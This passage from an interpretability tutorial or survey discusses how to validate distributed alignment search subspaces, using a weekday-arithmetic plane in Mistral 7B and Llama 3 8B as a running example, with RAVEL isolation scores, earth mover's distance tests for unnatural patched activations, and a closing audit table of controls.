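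XOR is an extreme case because its four input combinations give only 16 pairs of base and source. The 49 weekday prompts give 2,401 pairs, which constrain an explanation more, but a language model also has far more subspaces to choose from. One can check whether a weekday plane is unique by repeating the search with other methods or starting points and measuring the angles between the resulting planes. If two clearly different planes both work, one can set the first to Thursday and the second to Friday and see which day the model uses. Agreement between searches is some evidence that the plane is unique, but all the searches may share the same bias.

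An explanation may not always need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could accept any explanation that predicts or controls the model well enough, or require an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. The first option suits someone who wants to steer the model's weekday answers, but is less helpful for finding out where the model normally gets the day.

### New prompts, wordings and days

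A plane may work only on the prompts used to choose it. To check for this, researchers have to test it on new prompts and decide what should be new about them. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, tests two kinds of generalisation. One split tests new entities in familiar sentences, and the other tests familiar entities in new sentences. Both use half of the material for training and divide the rest between development and testing.

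A plane fitted to "Two days from Monday is" should also work for new sentences, such as "If today is Monday, the day after tomorrow is". Testing new entities is harder because there are only seven weekdays, but one can leave out each day in turn, fit the probe to the other six, calculate where the seventh should lie, and put an activation there. This is a demanding test of the circle. A linear map with five components and a constant can send six day averages to any six points, so only the seventh can reveal a bad fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix passed a similar test with numbers left out of the fit.

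Testing on held-out prompts guards against overfitting, but it doesn't help if the intervention works through the wrong pathway on every prompt. Intervening on the MLP direction in GPT-2 shifted the answer on new names and a new template, although the model doesn't normally use that pathway.

### Leaving other attributes alone

A patch that replaced everything about the word "Tuesday" with everything about "Thursday" would also change the starting day. To claim that a plane holds the weekday rather than the whole word and its context, researchers need to show that patching the plane leaves other attributes unchanged.

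RAVEL measures this directly. Suppose a researcher takes a "continent" feature from "Tokyo is a large city" and patches it into "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now answer "Asia". The same patch in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer at "French". The Cause score is the share of patches that change the target attribute to the source's value, and the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

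$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

A patch that does nothing scores 0 per cent for Cause and 100 per cent for Iso, while a whole-state patch that transfers every attribute scores the reverse. Both average 50 per cent, so a score slightly above that is weak evidence of a used feature.

Huang and colleagues also introduced a variant of DAS that trains the subspace on both goals at once. It scored highest of all the methods they tried on Llama2-7B, partly because it trains for what the benchmark measures. Its score still indicates how well a linear subspace can separate the attributes. Later benchmarks adopted the test, including the one by Mueller and colleagues, where DAS scored highest. *SAEBench* (2025) uses Cause and Iso to evaluate sparse autoencoders, with a trained mask that selects which of their features to transfer.

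Like IIA, these scores can fail to show that an effect is too large. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that, on RAVEL's city-to-language task, a DAS direction trained with cross-entropy at the readout of Llama-3.2-3B had a larger effect than the paper's whole-state patch on all 100 test pairs.

A weekday test could use a sentence such as "On Tuesday in March, Anna missed her train". Rotating the weekday plane should change the model's answer about the day but not its answers about the month or the name. The answer to whether it was a weekend should follow the day, just as a city's continent follows its country. In the arithmetic prompts, the duration needs the most attention, because the activation at "Monday" can already contain it. An isolation test has to leave the rest of the activation in place. The intervention by Engels and colleagues can't test any of this, because its averaging deletes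 the other attributes at that token.

A patch may fail because the plane is wrong or, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because the model represents the two attributes in overlapping dimensions. A successful patch could still act through a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use. For example, patching the hypothetical diagonal plane in an MLP would change only the weekday.

### Activations that no prompt produces

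A patch combines parts of two activations, and the model may never compute that combination by itself. If later layers react to it in an unusual way, the result says little about ordinary prompts. Grant and colleagues measured this departure for mean-difference patches, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and Boundless DAS. They paired each altered activation with the natural one it was meant to imitate, and compared the two clouds of points using the earth mover's distance:

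$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\hat{\mathbf{h}}_j\rVert.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ are natural activations, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_j$ are altered ones, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the cloud that moves from $\mathbf{h}_i$ to $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_j$. The formula gives the smallest average distance points must move to turn one cloud into the other. All three interventions produced distances larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues also measured distances to the nearest natural activations and estimated how common the altered ones would be.

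For a weekday patch, the natural counterpart is easy to obtain. Let $\mathbf{h}_{\text{Tue}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{Thu}}$ be the activations at the day token in "Two days from Tuesday is" and "Two days from Thursday is". After patching the weekday plane from the second into the first, the difference from the real Thursday activation is

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{Thu}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \big(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^\top\big)\big(\mathbf{h}_{\text{Thu}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{Tue}}\big).$$

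The departure is the part of the difference between the two days that lies outside the plane, so it also measures how much of the day's representation the plane leaves out. But we can't use it to choose the number of dimensions, because it shrinks as the subspace grows and disappears when we patch the whole state.

#### Harmless and harmful departures

An unusual activation isn't always a problem. If later layers depend only on the sign of a coordinate, setting it to 5 has the same effect as setting it to 2, even if no prompt produces a 5. Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if adding it to them leaves the output unchanged, provided that the researcher's claim is about the output and not the steps in between.

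They illustrate a harmful departure with three hidden units that read four numbers. The units use the weights (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The first two subtract 0.5, and every unit replaces a negative result with zero. The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. A mean-difference patch adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to the B activations:

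| Activation | Four numbers | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A's | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

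The patch turns both B's into A's, but the first B's new answer comes from the third unit, which is inactive in all four natural activations.

Grant and colleagues then move the patched activations to the nearest mixture of natural A's. The effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that the departure caused it. The last row of the table casts doubt on this, because the nearest mixture in both cases is the average of the two A's, and the network doesn't classify even that average as "A". The correction also removes the effect of the second patch, which used only a unit that is active for a natural A. Averages of natural activations can be unnatural. For instance, the centre of a weekday circle is the average of the activations for all seven days but doesn't represent any day.

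A patch's harmful effect may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the first patched activation still gives "A" until a context signal exceeds 0.75, when the network switches to a third answer. Without the patch, the signal would have to exceed 1.25 to cause that switch. A weekday patch that works in one template could likewise have side effects in another.

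Grant and colleagues propose an approximate test for harmful departures from natural activations. In a weekday example, the researcher takes the real Thursday activations closest to a patched one, fits a flat surface through them, and measures the patched activation's offset from that surface. The researcher then adds this offset to a range of natural activations. If the outputs hardly change, the offset is probably harmless, although nobody can try every context.

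#### Training patches to stay close to natural activations

The proposed remedy adds a term to the DAS loss. For each patch, the researcher averages natural activations that have the intended values of all the variables, and calls the result $\mathbf{h}_{\text{CL}}$, where CL stands for "counterfactual latent". The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\lVert\hat{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat{\mathbf{h}},\mathbf{h}_{\text{CL}}),$$

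where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. For the weekday patch above, the target would come from real prompts about two days from Thursday.

Grant and colleagues added this term to the Boundless DAS experiment on the price task. At a small weight, it lowered the earth mover's distance without changing the IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, two relevant features and 16 noise dimensions, they also used a version that applies only to the learned subspaces. Training on this loss alone, with no reward for the right answer, reduced the distance along the two features from 0.032 to 0.007. The IIA was 99.7 per cent with ordinary DAS and 99.9 per cent with the new loss.

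The more useful result is that the new loss did better than ordinary DAS when the researchers trained the subspace on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. Over 30 training runs, the distance on the training classes explained 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on the new ones. That is good evidence that departures matter in this artificial task, but the price-task experiment didn't show the same benefit for a language model. Grant and colleagues also caution that smaller departures don't rule out hidden pathways.

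### A subspace with another meaning

A patch can work reliably even if researchers mislabel the feature it changes. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, presented at ICML 2026, used DAS to study how three instruction-tuned models verify arithmetic. The researchers found a subspace that could steer wrong predictions towards correct ones, so it seemed to represent "arithmetic truth". On held-out samples, however, a probe for the truth performed at chance, while a probe for the model's own prediction was right every time. Step-by-step reasoning corrected the models' answers by bypassing the subspace.

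A model's prediction matches the truth whenever the model is right, so only its mistakes can distinguish the two. If a probe can read the prediction perfectly, a truth probe should be able to match the model's accuracy by reading the same prediction. The truth probe's failure suggests that the models were right only about half the time on these samples.

A subspace for the output day could hold the correct day or only the day the model is about to output. Many DAS studies keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, where the two days are the same, so the difference is hard to detect. Mistral's wrong answers were mostly one day early, so a probe on those prompts could distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues ran a similar test by patching from month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, and they usually recovered the correct sum.

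The starting-day plane might also represent the word that names the day, with later layers computing which day it means. The 49 prompts can't separate the two because they always use the same word for a given day. Abbreviations, a second language, or a description such as "the day after Monday" could separate them. A probe alone would not be enough, so one would also have to repeat the patch with the new wordings.

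### An audit of the weekday plane

The audit below concerns the plane that Engels and colleagues fitted at the day token in the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They chose the plane by variance and a probe, without using its effect on the output, and compared patching it with patching the whole layer. Both decisions support the view that the plane is a used feature. This selection method also makes a dormant pathway less likely, because such a pathway needs a mixture of a direction that varies and one that hardly does. Principal components would tend to isolate the varying direction, and if that direction were disconnected from the output, patching it would do nothing.

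Unless another source is named, the results in the third column come from their experiments.

| Control | Passing result | What published work reports | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-layer patch | The plane has a similar effect, not a larger one | Nearly equal in early layers, with the rest of the activation averaged; weaker when only the circle changed | The separate effects of the plane and of everything outside it |
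| Random planes with equal displacement | Much smaller effect | The closest baseline replaces the activation with its average | Random planes, and circles with the days in the wrong order |
| Untrained network | The circle fits clearly worse | The main experiments cover trained models only | The same probe in an untrained copy |
| New wordings and days | Same effect as before | One template per task, but a plane from an autoencoder trained on general text also worked | Other templates, and a day left out of the fit |
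| Other attributes | Duration, month and names stay the same | The averaging deletes them at the day token | Rotation with the rest of the activation left in place |
| Natural activations | The patched activation is close to that of a real prompt | Gupta and colleagues found that Mistral's later layers react least to small changes at the seven days | The distance from real activations, and whether the departure is harmless |
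| Meaning | The plane follows the day however the prompt names it | Every prompt uses the day's ordinary name | Abbreviations, other languages and descriptions |
| Dormant pathway | The effect survives without the disconnected part | The plane is in the residual stream, which has few or no exactly disconnected directions | Which components write to the plane and which read from it |
| Uniqueness | Different searches find the same plane | The autoencoder plane did slightly worse at layer 8 and much better at layer 6 | The angle between the planes, and patches that set them to different days |
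| Patches between tasks | Predictable answers in both directions | At the last token of Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues' subspaces passed, though less cleanly for weekdays than for months | Whether rotating the day at its own token changes the later sum as predicted |
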